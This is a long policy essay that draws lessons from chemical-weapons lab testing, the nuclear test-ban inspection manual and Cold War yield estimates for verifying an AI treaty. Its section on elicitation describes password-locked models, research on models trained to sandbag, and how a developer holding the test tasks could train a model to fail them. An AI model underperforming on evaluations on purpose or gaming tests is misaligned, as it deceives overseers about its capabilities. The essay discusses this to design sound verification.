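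Since 2016 the OPCW has kept a separate list of laboratories for biomedical samples from people or animals. Laboratories on this list need two As, or an A and a B, in their last two tests. The results of one Moroccan police laboratory show why a single list would mislead. In the 2025 biomedical test it found none of the four added chemicals and reported two that were absent. A few months later, as an unscored trial participant in the environmental test, it identified all seven chemicals.

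The OPCW doesn't rely on a single laboratory, even a designated one. According to *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024), written from the position of a designated laboratory's head, the OPCW gives the samples new codes and sends them to two laboratories, together with controls and blanks, which contain none of the chemicals in question. The two sets of findings can then be compared, and the controls show whether either laboratory has made a basic error. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation never discloses which laboratories took part in a particular case.

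### Who passes

In March 2026 the environmental list had 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. Four laboratories, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, have grades below what the rule requires. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States have two laboratories each. Brazil has the only listed laboratory in Latin America. Africa has none, although laboratories from Algeria, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania have entered recent tests.

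The table gives the results of three of these tests. It leaves out trial participants and the laboratories that helped run each test, which receive an A if they do that job properly. The environmental figures come from OPCW and OPCW (2026), and the biomedical ones from OPCW (2025).

| Test | Regular participants | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56th environmental, October 2024 to March 2025 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 (late) |
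| 58th environmental, October 2025 to March 2026 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10th biomedical, February to August 2025 | 24 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The higher grades in the second environmental test don't show that laboratories improved, because the chemicals and many of the participants were different. Grades can also depend heavily on one difficult chemical. Five of the eight laboratories with a B in the 58th test would have had an A if they had supplied better data on N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine.

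In the biomedical test, the four added chemicals were two Novichok agents and the acids they break down into. Twenty-two laboratories identified all four, about five years after the agents were listed in the convention's schedules.

Laboratories from rival countries also check each other's work. According to OPCW (2025), a British defence laboratory was to help prepare the samples for the next biomedical test, and a Chinese military laboratory was to help evaluate the results. The environmental list includes two Russian laboratories and Britain's Porton Down.

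### Changing the methods without changing the treaty

None of the tools that the laboratories use is in the convention's annexes, so governments don't need Article XV to update them. Specialists revise the recommended operating procedures that laboratories can follow when handling and analysing samples. The Secretariat writes the documents that govern the proficiency tests, and it reissued or revised all four of those for environmental tests in April 2024 and again in April 2025. For biomedical tests, the 2015 decision explicitly lets the Secretariat change the criteria by sending a new version to the laboratories, but member states kept control of the main points, such as the grades a laboratory needs.

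The OPCW updates its reference data more slowly. To identify a substance, a chemist compares its measurements with those of a known sample, and the OPCW keeps validated measurements in its Central Analytical Database. In 1997, governments agreed on how to update the database. National authorities nominate experts to a Validation Group, which judges whether new data are technically sound. The Executive Council then approves the data by a decision, without involving any parliament, as in the OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Scheduled Chemicals* (2024) and *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025).

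OPCW's *Report of the Sixtieth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2025) shows the limits of this system. The only data on scheduled chemicals that the group recommended that September covered 29 members of one Novichok family, which had been on Schedule 1 since 2020. Governments had added the whole family with one entry, but laboratories need measurements of individual chemicals. The group was also working through about 350 data sets that it had already evaluated, some of them many years earlier, but that had never reached the Council for approval.

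One of the rescued data sets concerned the thiomorpholine compound that lowered so many grades in the 58th test. The database had included two other kinds of measurement of the compound since its 2018 edition, so a general lack of reference data does not explain the laboratories' weak evidence, though there may have been other reasons for it.

A new kind of test can also take a long time to develop. The OPCW began exercises on toxins from living organisms in 2016, but ten years later it still had no official test for these toxins whose results counted for designation. By then it had run seven exercises and two trial tests. OPCW (2026) describes the second trial, which used ricin, a poison from castor beans, as a second step towards an official test.

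### What AI evaluators have done together

The AI evaluators' network has run joint exercises in which several national institutes test the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 that tested the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up answers that a supplied text didn't support. A 2025 exercise covered AI agents and included tasks on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

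Joint exercises like these can show where a protocol is ambiguous. If one team gets a higher score, the others can look for the difference in prompts, settings or scoring and specify it in the next version. But the exercises can't be used to grade the teams, because nobody knows what the model's score should have been. Five institutes that all use the same weak harness will agree and all be wrong, as 16 laboratories were about one chemical.

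In the United States, California's AB 1405 (2026) concerns a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 (2026) concerns a duty to carry out audits. A government can use a registry to identify auditors, but to learn whether they can find an ability that a model doesn't readily show, it would have to make registration depend on some kind of test.

### A proficiency test for elicitation

An organiser could build such a test by taking a model that can do a certain task, such as finding flaws in software, and training it to fail unless the prompt contains a secret password. The organiser can use the password to measure the hidden ability, while the laboratories receive the model without the password and have to recover the ability.

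Suppose the model scores 70 percent with the password and 10 percent without it. A laboratory that reaches 67 percent has recovered 57 of the 60 hidden points, or 95 percent of the hidden ability, and one that reaches 40 percent has recovered half. The organiser could grade laboratories on that scale and, like the OPCW, ask for evidence, in this case the full records of the model's attempts.

Experiments with such models suggest that the test is feasible, but its difficulty would have to be set carefully. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models in this way and then tried to unlock them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough. When the testers could only grade the model's answers, rewarding good ones often worked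 too. A simple password lock would therefore be too easy for a laboratory that is allowed to fine-tune.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a harder lock for *The Elicitation Game*. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered what the model could do, and better prompts did not. A proficiency test with this lock would be a poor measure of a tester's skill if some laboratories could fine-tune the model and others could only send it questions. The treaty would have to specify what access inspectors get before anyone could design a fair test for them.

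AI tests can also produce the equivalent of a false positive, because fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as reveal abilities it already had. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another team could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes raised the scores of the ordinary ones too.

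The organiser could address this by using blanks, as the OPCW does, and sending a few models that had never had the ability along with the locked ones. If a laboratory's method produced a high score on a blank, the laboratory would have been teaching the model. The organiser shouldn't say how many of the models were blanks.

Password locks, though, don't test whether a laboratory would notice a weak harness, like the one that held back GPT-5.6 Sol. To test that, an organiser could score an ordinary model using an unpublished elicitation method, then see which laboratories came close to that score on their own. The test would work only while the method stayed secret. The organiser would also have to be better at elicitation than the laboratories it was grading, which is hard to guarantee because developers may have the best methods.

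### The missing answer key

The OPCW knows what is in a test sample because someone added the chemicals deliberately, but nobody knows the upper limit of a frontier model's abilities, including the company that trained it. Even the 70 percent in the invented example is only the score the organiser obtained with the password, and a skilled laboratory might get 80 percent.

A laboratory's good record in proficiency tests is strong evidence about its work on real samples from the site of an attack, even though their contents are also unknown. The test chemicals are the same as those found in real cases, or close relatives, and behave in the same way. An ability planted in an AI model, however, may be quite unlike one that arose in ordinary training. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations. Nobody could write such demonstrations for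 an ability beyond that of any human expert, which is roughly the kind a red line would be meant to catch.

Controls would also be harder to disguise in AI testing. Chemists can't tell a recoded control from a real sample by looking at it, but an evaluator that received a small locked model alongside a new frontier model would know within minutes which was which, and could save its best efforts for the one that counted towards its grade.

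Sending the same model to two evaluators would still help, but their results would be combined differently. In chemistry, two laboratories that independently find the same nerve agent strengthen each other's findings. With AI models, one documented success can be enough, because a model that has broken into a well-defended network under fair conditions can evidently do so. If the evaluators disagree, the treaty could count the higher score, unless leaked questions or excessive training explain it. If they agree on a low score, the model may be harmless, or both evaluators may have missed the same capability.

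A proficiency test could therefore disqualify weak evaluators without certifying that the good ones had found everything. The test would still be useful, particularly if governments had to accept each other's results. A state whose laboratory had recovered 95 percent of a planted ability would deserve more trust in its findings about a rival's model than one whose laboratory had recovered half.

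## The unfinished inspection manual of the nuclear test ban treaty

The OPCW can revise its laboratories' procedures because the chemical weapons convention is in force and its Executive Council can approve changes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996 but has no such council because it is not yet in force. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it will enter into force only after all 44 listed states have ratified it. By November 2026, 188 countries had signed it, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), but some of the 44 had still not ratified. If the treaty enters into force, its inspectors will work from a manual that governments have been drafting since the 1990s.

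### What the treaty left for later

The CTBTO, the organisation that will carry out the treaty, for now consists of a Preparatory Commission of the states that have signed and a provisional staff. It already runs a worldwide network of stations that record ground tremors, sound waves in air and water, and traces of radioactivity. The network can locate a suspicious event, but CTBTO (2025) expects final confirmation to come from inspectors on the ground.

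The treaty text in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) sets tight deadlines for on-site inspections. Any party may request one, and the 51-member Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide, with 30 votes needed for approval. The team must arrive within six days of the request and may stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension.

The treaty and its protocol contain much less detail on how inspectors should do the work. When the signatories created the Preparatory Commission in November 1996, they told it to write a manual "containing all appropriate legal, technical and administrative procedures" and a list of equipment. The first Conference of the States Parties has to approve both, and it cannot meet until the treaty is in force. The treaty is not yet in force, so the manual would still be a draft even if its text were perfect.

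### Drafting and field exercises

The Commission's Working Group B, which deals with verification, negotiates the manual's text. The UN's *On-site inspection operational manual* (1998) contains a 68-page initial draft of a single chapter, and the UN's *Drafting elements of on-site inspection operational manual* (1999) runs to 109 pages. The CTBTO's *Model text for the draft OSI Operational Manual* (2008) has 252 pages.

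Later that year the CTBTO tried out its procedures on a former nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. According to a cable on Working Group B's August 2009 session, US Mission UNVIE Vienna's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2009), the CTBTO's head told delegates that the exercise had been 10 to 100 times larger than any previous one under an arms control agreement. It had taken three years to prepare and had occupied about a third of his staff for six months.

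The exercise gave the negotiators new facts. Iranian experts believed it took at least ten days to analyse recordings of the small aftershocks that can follow an underground explosion, but in Kazakhstan it had taken four or five. The staff also wanted seismometers three to five kilometres apart, instead of three to six, because field tests had shown that detection worsened at wider spacing. The people playing the inspected state had not known some of its main obligations, so the staff proposed listing them in the manual.

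In 2009 the official leading the drafting presented a plan to go through the model text in eight sessions, two a year, ending in 2013. The staff also planned another large exercise for 2013, but it took place in Jordan in 2014, after a smaller one in Hungary. The CTBTO returned to Hungary in 2024 for an exercise covering 382 square kilometres, according to the news site Scoop, and planned the next full one for 2025. Sri Lanka, the intended host, withdrew in February 2025.

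Namibia took over, and the exercise there began on 10 October 2026 and was due to last until 20 November. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. The experts searched some 900 square kilometres for planted sites, close to the treaty's limit of 1,000 (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026).

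Governments were still revising the draft manual in 2025, but the CTBTO froze the version for Namibia so that trainees could learn a stable text. *On-site Inspection Procedures and Methodology* describes the more detailed procedures and work instructions that CTBTO staff write and then revise after exercises. In November 2025, ten experts from eight countries made the first systematic comparison of these documents with the draft manual. The procedures had therefore been developing for years without a full check against the text that inspectors are meant to follow.

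### Three disputes in the draft

Under managed access, an inspected state may restrict access to protect its national security, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has complied. In 2009 the United States proposed that the inspected state should help inspectors move their equipment into and out of the inspection area. Iran objected that equipment might then be moving around a country continuously, and Russia worried about conflicts with national laws. Delegates could not agree on the wording and left it in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text.

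The question is partly technical, because aftershocks fade and a seismic network needs instruments in the right places soon after the event. If a state closes off a valley, it may leave a gap in the network where the explosion took place. But the state might have a military reason unrelated to testing for closing the valley, and seismologists cannot judge how much secrecy that reason justifies.

Instruments used near a sensitive site may also record secrets that have nothing to do with a nuclear test. The staff were building a system to manage all the data from an inspection, and American experts warned that inspectors might enter a recording that the inspected state only later recognised as classified. A small group of experts worked through possible cases and found that secret data could reach the general system unless somebody screened it first. A British expert estimated that only a few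 percent of the data would be so sensitive. The draft also had three levels of confidentiality. Whoever assigns these levels partly controls what the inspection can find, and the American delegation feared that states could abuse them to keep data from the inspectors.

Iran also tried to use the manual to strengthen the inspected state's position. The treaty requires inspectors to leave "as soon as possible", and Iran wanted a limit of 72 hours, although the team in Kazakhstan had needed six days. The treaty also allows a request for an inspection to rely on intelligence that governments gather themselves, for example by satellite. In a more ambitious proposal, Iran wanted the Executive Council to consider such evidence only after reaching consensus that it was relevant and properly obtained. Any member could then have kept the evidence out, although the treaty requires only 30 of 51 votes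 to approve the inspection itself. The American delegation replied that the proposal went beyond the treaty and had no place in a manual.

AI negotiators could expect similar arguments. A state whose company was under inspection might claim that a full record of the model's attempts would reveal trade or military secrets. It might also demand the source code of the test software, as Russia did in Vienna for all inspection software. The CTBTO's staff suggested checking a digital fingerprint of the software instead, to prove that nobody had altered it. An AI inspectorate would have more reason to prefer the fingerprint, because a developer who had the full test software and tasks could train a model to fail them.

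### What Article VII can change

Article VII of the test ban treaty has a simplified procedure for purely administrative or technical changes, which closely resembles the one governments used to add Novichok agents to the chemical schedules. The procedure applies to the parts of the protocol on the monitoring network and on confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of large chemical explosions. It also applies to two annexes, which list the monitoring stations and the measurements used to screen out events such as earthquakes.

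The steps and deadlines are the same as in the chemical convention. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Director-General only evaluates a proposal's consequences and leaves any recommendation to the Executive Council, which also judges whether the change qualifies for simplified amendment. If a party objects and consensus fails, the Conference can still approve the change by a two-thirds vote.

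The simplified procedure does not apply to the protocol's rules on inspections. The manual is easier to change than either the treaty or its protocol because it is not legally part of the treaty.

| To change | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty articles or the protocol's inspection rules | an Amendment Conference, followed by ratification | one vote against, or one state that votes in favour and never ratifies |
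| Station lists and other technical parts of the protocol | the Executive Council, unless a party objects | an objection, if two thirds of the Conference do not then support the change |
| An operational manual | the Executive Council, on a proposal from the staff | fewer than 34 of the Council's 51 members in favour |

Nobody can use these routes yet. Article VII allows proposals only "after the entry into force", and until then there is no Director-General to receive them and no Council or Conference to decide on them. The signatories can still revise the draft manual, because it binds nobody, but they cannot correct the protocol. If experience shows that a rule on inspections is unworkable, they have to draft the manual to accommodate it.

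Iran also sought to make the easiest route harder by proposing that a substantive change to the manual apply to a state only after that state had approved it. The United States replied that inspectors could end up with different procedures for different countries. The proposal went into the draft in brackets. If an AI treaty had such a rule, a government could keep its companies' models under an old testing protocol simply by not replying to a request to approve the new one.

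### Politics or the missing date

One explanation for the delay is that states are drafting the manual by consensus, so any of them can hold up technical text for political reasons. Much in the cable supports this. Iran rejected the drafting plan, opposed any deadline and refused to let expert workshops prepare text for the manual. Formally, a two-thirds majority of the Preparatory Commission could outvote a reluctant state on matters of substance. But neither Iran nor the United States had ratified the treaty in 2009, and it cannot enter into force without both. Outvoting either would have risked losing a ratification the treaty needed.

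The cable is one delegation's account of a few days of talks. The United States also contributed to the delay. A senior member of the CTBTO's staff told the session that technical work on inspections had clearly declined in 2000, when important participants, including the United States, left the programme. Despite the politics, delegates accepted most of the American edits and agreed on a definition of "substantive" changes without much argument.

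The other explanation is that nobody needs a finished manual while the treaty has no date for entry into force. Iran itself argued that the staff's plans should take account of the prospects for entry into force. On this reading the delay was useful, because a text agreed in 1999 would have lacked the evidence from Kazakhstan. But negotiators could have agreed on a clean draft and revised it after each exercise, so learning from exercises is a poor reason to leave the brackets in place. Exercises with a volunteer host and planted sites also cannot show how a government with something to hide would behave, which is what the dispute over managed access is about.

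The states that left the manual unfinished also built most of the treaty's monitoring network, without knowing when the treaty would enter into force. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of 321 planned stations, and that year Working Group B approved the use of a newer algorithm for detecting events from the network's data. The network already watches for tests and supplies data for tsunami warnings, whereas an inspection manual has no official use until the treaty is in force. The stations also operate with the consent of their host states, while inspectors would be entering a country under suspicion. The lack of a date for entry into force probably explains why states could leave the manual unfinished, but politics better explains why they kept disagreeing about access and secrecy in particular.

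### Signing an AI treaty before its test exists

The test ban can partly function without its manual because most people agree on what a nuclear explosion is and the stations can detect one. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, although the treaty is not the only reason for the decline. An AI red line would depend much more on its protocol. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed so much between harnesses that a government could not know what it was agreeing to ban until it knew how inspectors would test.

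A government might therefore wait to see the finished protocol before ratifying, while the drafters waited for ratifications before making their hardest compromises. The states with the strongest models would gain the most from the delay, because their companies could keep developing them without an agreed test.

If politics is the main cause of such delays, negotiators should not sign a treaty that leaves states to write the testing protocol later by consensus. They could attach an interim protocol that applies until the parties replace it, so that a deadlock would leave them with a flawed test instead of none. But the interim test would quickly become outdated, and a state whose models could pass it would have little reason to help replace it. The treaty could therefore have experts draft each new edition and let a majority of the parties approve it.

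If the missing date matters more, the entry-into-force clause deserves as much attention as the protocol. If the treaty took effect after a fixed number of ratifications, including some but not all of the leading AI states, no single one of them could block it, but it might bind only states whose models raised little concern. Governments could also agree to run trial tests before entry into force, as the CTBTO does with its monitoring stations, and publish the results under a frozen edition of the protocol. The trials would show whether laboratories in different countries got the same score from the same model. Negotiators would still have to decide before signature whether a government must hand over a model it calls a military secret.

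## How new yield estimates changed apparent breaches of the 150-kiloton test limit

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The limit never changed, but American scientists kept revising the formula they used to estimate Soviet yields, and each revision changed which Soviet tests seemed to exceed it.

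The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a former negotiator recalls expecting 100, 200 or 300 kilotons and says the delegation left the decision to the US and Soviet leaders. The treaty did not include a formula for measuring yields. Each side was to check the other's compliance using its own "national technical means", which for Soviet tests meant mostly seismometers outside the Soviet Union.

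Under a protocol, the two sides would exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of a few tests, so that each could calibrate its instruments. But the protocol would take effect only on ratification, and the US Senate did not consent, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. The treaty therefore went unratified for 16 years, although both governments announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit.

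### From a seismic signal to a yield

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth as an earthquake does. Seismologists measure the P waves, which arrive first, correct for distance and take a logarithm. The result is the magnitude, m, and a wave ten times larger adds one unit to it. Magnitude and yield are related by

m = a + b log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Seismologists find a and b by fitting the line to explosions whose yields they know. To estimate an unknown yield, they turn the formula round: Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

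The United States knew the yields of its own tests and of some French ones in the Sahara, but of hardly any Soviet ones. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by an agency that advised the US Congress, the early formulas assumed that explosions in granite followed the same line everywhere. The government's own constants were secret, but Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published ones for the two main test sites:

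- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y)
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

A 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150) = 6.082, while the same explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of only 5.68. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet signal would get a log yield of (6.082 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.669, or 467 kilotons, more than three times the actual yield. Any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would appear to breach the limit.

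The difference comes from the rock deep below the sites. Nevada is in a geologically young region, and the hot, possibly partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock below Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits them strongly. Seismologists could detect this without access to the Soviet site because surface waves largely bypass the hot rock. They compared the two kinds of wave from the same explosion and found that the P waves from American tests were weak relative to the surface waves.

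Analysts corrected for the difference by subtracting a bias from the magnitude of a Soviet test before applying the Nevada formula. With the published constants, the size of the bias changes the estimate for a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk as follows.

| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| none | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 199 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

Each additional tenth of a magnitude unit in the correction cuts the yield estimate by a quarter. Seismologists could reasonably disagree by a tenth, which was enough to change whether a test seemed to meet the 150-kiloton limit or exceed it by a third.

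### Accusations and corrections

In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* had reported three years earlier that the administration refused to seek ratification unless the Soviet Union agreed to better verification.

The suspicion rested on two observations. Several Soviet tests had much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and the largest tests in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. The yields inferred from the first observation depended on the bias between the test sites. The second had other possible explanations, such as the Soviet Union moving its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued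 that the claims of cheating came from a failure to allow properly for the differences between the sites.

Panels of seismologists advising the government also repeatedly recommended a larger bias, and the government raised it several times in the decade before the Office of Technology Assessment's report. Each increase lowered the estimates for past tests as well as new ones, whereas governments froze their baselines under the Kyoto Protocol.

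The agency reproduced estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest Kazakh tests from 1976 to 1986. With a bias of 0.35 and surface waves included where available, the estimates averaged 149.7 kilotons. The highest, for a test in December 1981, was 161 kilotons, or 176 from P waves alone. With a smaller bias, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 seemed to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts estimated their yields the same way.

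Random error alone would produce some apparent breaches. Officials put the uncertainty of seismic estimates at a factor of two, so 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, the chance of at least one reading of 225 or more would be 92 percent. But random error is unlikely to hide repeated cheating. The chance that a 300-kiloton test reads 150 or below is less than one in 40, and the chance that three such tests all do is about one in 64,000. A systematic error is more dangerous because it shifts every reading in the same direction.

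The agency concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. This judgment was about the overall pattern of tests and could not prove that every test had stayed within the limit. The agency compared the problem to enforcing speed limits, where police allow for errors in radar and speedometers, and suggested that only an estimated yield of about 180 to 190 kilotons would make a breach likely.

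American officials also began to demand more accurate yield estimates. In 1974 they had accepted an uncertainty of about a factor of 2.5, as measured by later conventions. By 1987 they wanted a factor of 1.3, and many people believed they chose that figure because it matched the performance of a new measuring system the administration was promoting.

### Calibration and the 1990 protocol

To determine the bias directly, seismologists needed an independent measurement of a Soviet explosion's yield. CORRTEX, the system the administration favoured, could provide one. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb, the expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The method requires foreign staff and equipment at the test site.

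The Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to let Americans use CORRTEX to measure the yields of one or two Soviet tests, and in January 1988 teams from each country visited the other's test site to prepare for that year's joint experiments. The Office of Technology Assessment saw the Soviet offer as evidence of compliance, because calibration would also improve the estimates of past tests and so could expose any earlier cheating.

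Calibration did not produce a single correct formula for the whole Semipalatinsk site. Ringdal (1989) compared Norwegian seismic records with the available Soviet yield figures and found that the north-eastern and south-western parts of one testing area there had different biases. Seismologists were still refining the constants decades later. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) presents another formula for the site, checked against yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

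The two governments replaced the original protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. According to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the new protocol provides for CORRTEX-type measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35 kilotons. The parties needed ratification to give each other these new rights of access, but they had never needed it to improve a yield formula, because each side used its own. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the parties adjust their coefficients together and are all bound by the result.

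### When a better test changes the obligation

The American revisions were purely technical because the treaty limited the explosion's yield, which does not depend on how anyone measures it. If the treaty had instead forbidden tests above magnitude 5.7 as calculated by an annexed formula, a new formula would have changed what the Soviet Union was allowed to explode. An AI treaty could similarly set its red line at an ability that the testing protocol estimates, or at a score under the protocol. A revision that improves the estimate would leave a limit on ability unchanged, but nearly any revision that affects scores would change a limit defined by a score.

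If a dispute would continue even if every party knew all the relevant facts, it is about what the parties agreed to forbid. The argument about bias in the yield estimates was instead about the facts, because it would have ended if the Soviet Union had handed over the true yields and the Americans had believed them.

If a model succeeds in 10 percent of single attempts to break into a test network, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n.

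| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent |
| 5 | 41 percent |
| 7 | 52 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent |

If the threshold is 50 percent and the parties move from one attempt to ten, a model can cross the red line without having changed. It would now need to succeed in only 6.7 percent of single attempts instead of half. To keep the limit as strict as before, the parties would have to raise the threshold to 99.9 percent.

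Even that conversion works only for a single task. If a model's 10 percent success rate is an average over many tasks, the model may always succeed at a tenth of them and never at the rest, and extra attempts would then add nothing. Depending on the mix of tasks, the average chance of at least one success in ten attempts could be anywhere from 10 to 65 percent.

Everyone in this example could know the model's exact success rate and still disagree about whether the model should be legal. An attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm gets one attempt, while an attacker who can try all week without being noticed gets many. The number of attempts in the test depends on which attacker the treaty is meant to stop, so changing that number changes the obligation unless the treaty already specifies the attacker. If the red line covered any model able to break in within a week of unnoticed attempts,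 allowing only one attempt would be a measurement error, like using the Nevada formula for tests in Kazakhstan.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of harness, so the treaty would have to specify whose tools the model is assumed to have.

A test's yield depends partly on how yield is defined. American scientists defined the kiloton as 10^12 calories but counted only energy released promptly, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no generally accepted definition of "prompt". The United States and the Soviet Union may therefore have measured yields slightly differently, though this hardly mattered for bombs. With AI, the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time assumed in the definition of a banned capability could determine whether most systems have it, so a treaty that simply banned "the ability to break into a well-defended network" would leave most of the disagreement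 unresolved.

The yield dispute is an easier case than updating AI tests, because the American revisions cleared the Soviet Union, while a stronger test harness would usually count against one of the parties. Yields could also be measured by a second, independent method, CORRTEX, and AI evaluators have no equivalent.

### Subsequent agreement and evolving interpretation

Treaty law already distinguishes interpreting a treaty from amending it. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account any later agreement between the parties about its interpretation or application. Such an agreement doesn't need ratification. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission, which drafts statements of international law, concluded that parties who make such an agreement are presumed to be interpreting their treaty, not changing it.

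The United States and the Soviet Union reached a very similar agreement. The treaty's text forbids any test above 150 kilotons, but designers cannot predict a yield exactly. In talks after signature, in 1974 and 1976, the two sides agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Either side could ask for consultations about such breaches, and the United States said it would check that they were not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. Read strictly, this understanding allows tests that the text forbids, but the text did not have to be amended because the only two parties agreed.

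A hundred treaty parties could rarely all agree on a new interpretation. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as a subsequent agreement on interpretation, because some had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's. If a majority voted to reinterpret an AI red line, any government that voted against it could raise the same objection, unless the treaty gave the majority that power.

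Courts can also let the meaning of a word change over time. In 2009 the same court held that an 1858 treaty giving Costa Rica the right to navigate a river for purposes of commerce also covered tourism. It reasoned that when parties use a general term in a treaty meant to last, they can be presumed to expect its meaning to evolve. By that logic, a red line that referred to a model's "ability" could cover what testers later learned to elicit, but one that specified 50 percent on a named edition of a test probably could not. The general wording is easier to keep up to date, but developers can rely on it less.

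### Who should decide what counts as technical

If a treaty has an easy procedure for technical changes, someone has to decide which changes qualify. A technical body can rerun a set of models under both versions of a protocol and report how many cross the threshold. It is less suited to deciding how many attempts the protocol should assume an attacker gets. It would also be setting the limits of its own power, since it would keep control of every change it called technical. A political council has the authority to decide, but its members have worse incentives, because governments whose models were about to fail would call any revision a new obligation and their rivals would call it better measurement.

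Drafters could avoid many of these quarrels by writing the assumed number of attempts, time, computing budget and kind of tools into the definition of the red line, and making those hard to change. The technical body could then revise everything else if it published a comparison of old and new results. A government that thought the body had overstepped could appeal to the council, but the revision would stand unless a large majority overturned it. Otherwise a single government could hold up changes to an AI protocol by objecting, as Russia did with the Novichok listing.

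Some governments would also want any revision that put a party in breach to go through the harder amendment procedure, and they would have a fair argument. The Soviet Union presumably knew the yields of its own tests and could obey the limit whatever formula the Americans used, whereas a revised AI protocol could put a developer in breach even if it had acted in good faith.

But the safeguard would make a protocol hardest to correct when the correction mattered most. A government could also abuse it by claiming that a secret model of its own would fail the new test. And the safeguard would treat the same science differently depending on who benefited. If the hot rock had been under Kazakhstan instead of Nevada, the same seismology would have raised the estimates of Soviet yields, and it would be strange to call that correction an amendment to the treaty merely because it was unwelcome.

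It is better to address the unfairness to developers through the consequences of a failed test than through the procedure. Under the 1974 understanding, exceeding the limit was not always a treaty violation. An AI treaty could similarly require consultations after the first failure under a revised protocol and find a party in breach only if it then did nothing. However, the superpowers were excusing slight excesses in explosions that were already over. A model whose test result has gone from 10 to 65 percent is far over the limit and may still be running, so the consultations would need a short deadline and probably a suspension of the model while they lasted.

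## Delegated acts, codes of practice and late standards under the EU AI Act

In the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states, EU legislators had to separate technical rules from political ones. They wrote the main duties into the law and left most of the technical detail to documents that the Commission, outside experts or standards bodies can update more easily. These easier routes have not always been faster. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote, amended the law itself in about eight months, partly because standards that the Commission had requested three years earlier were not ready.

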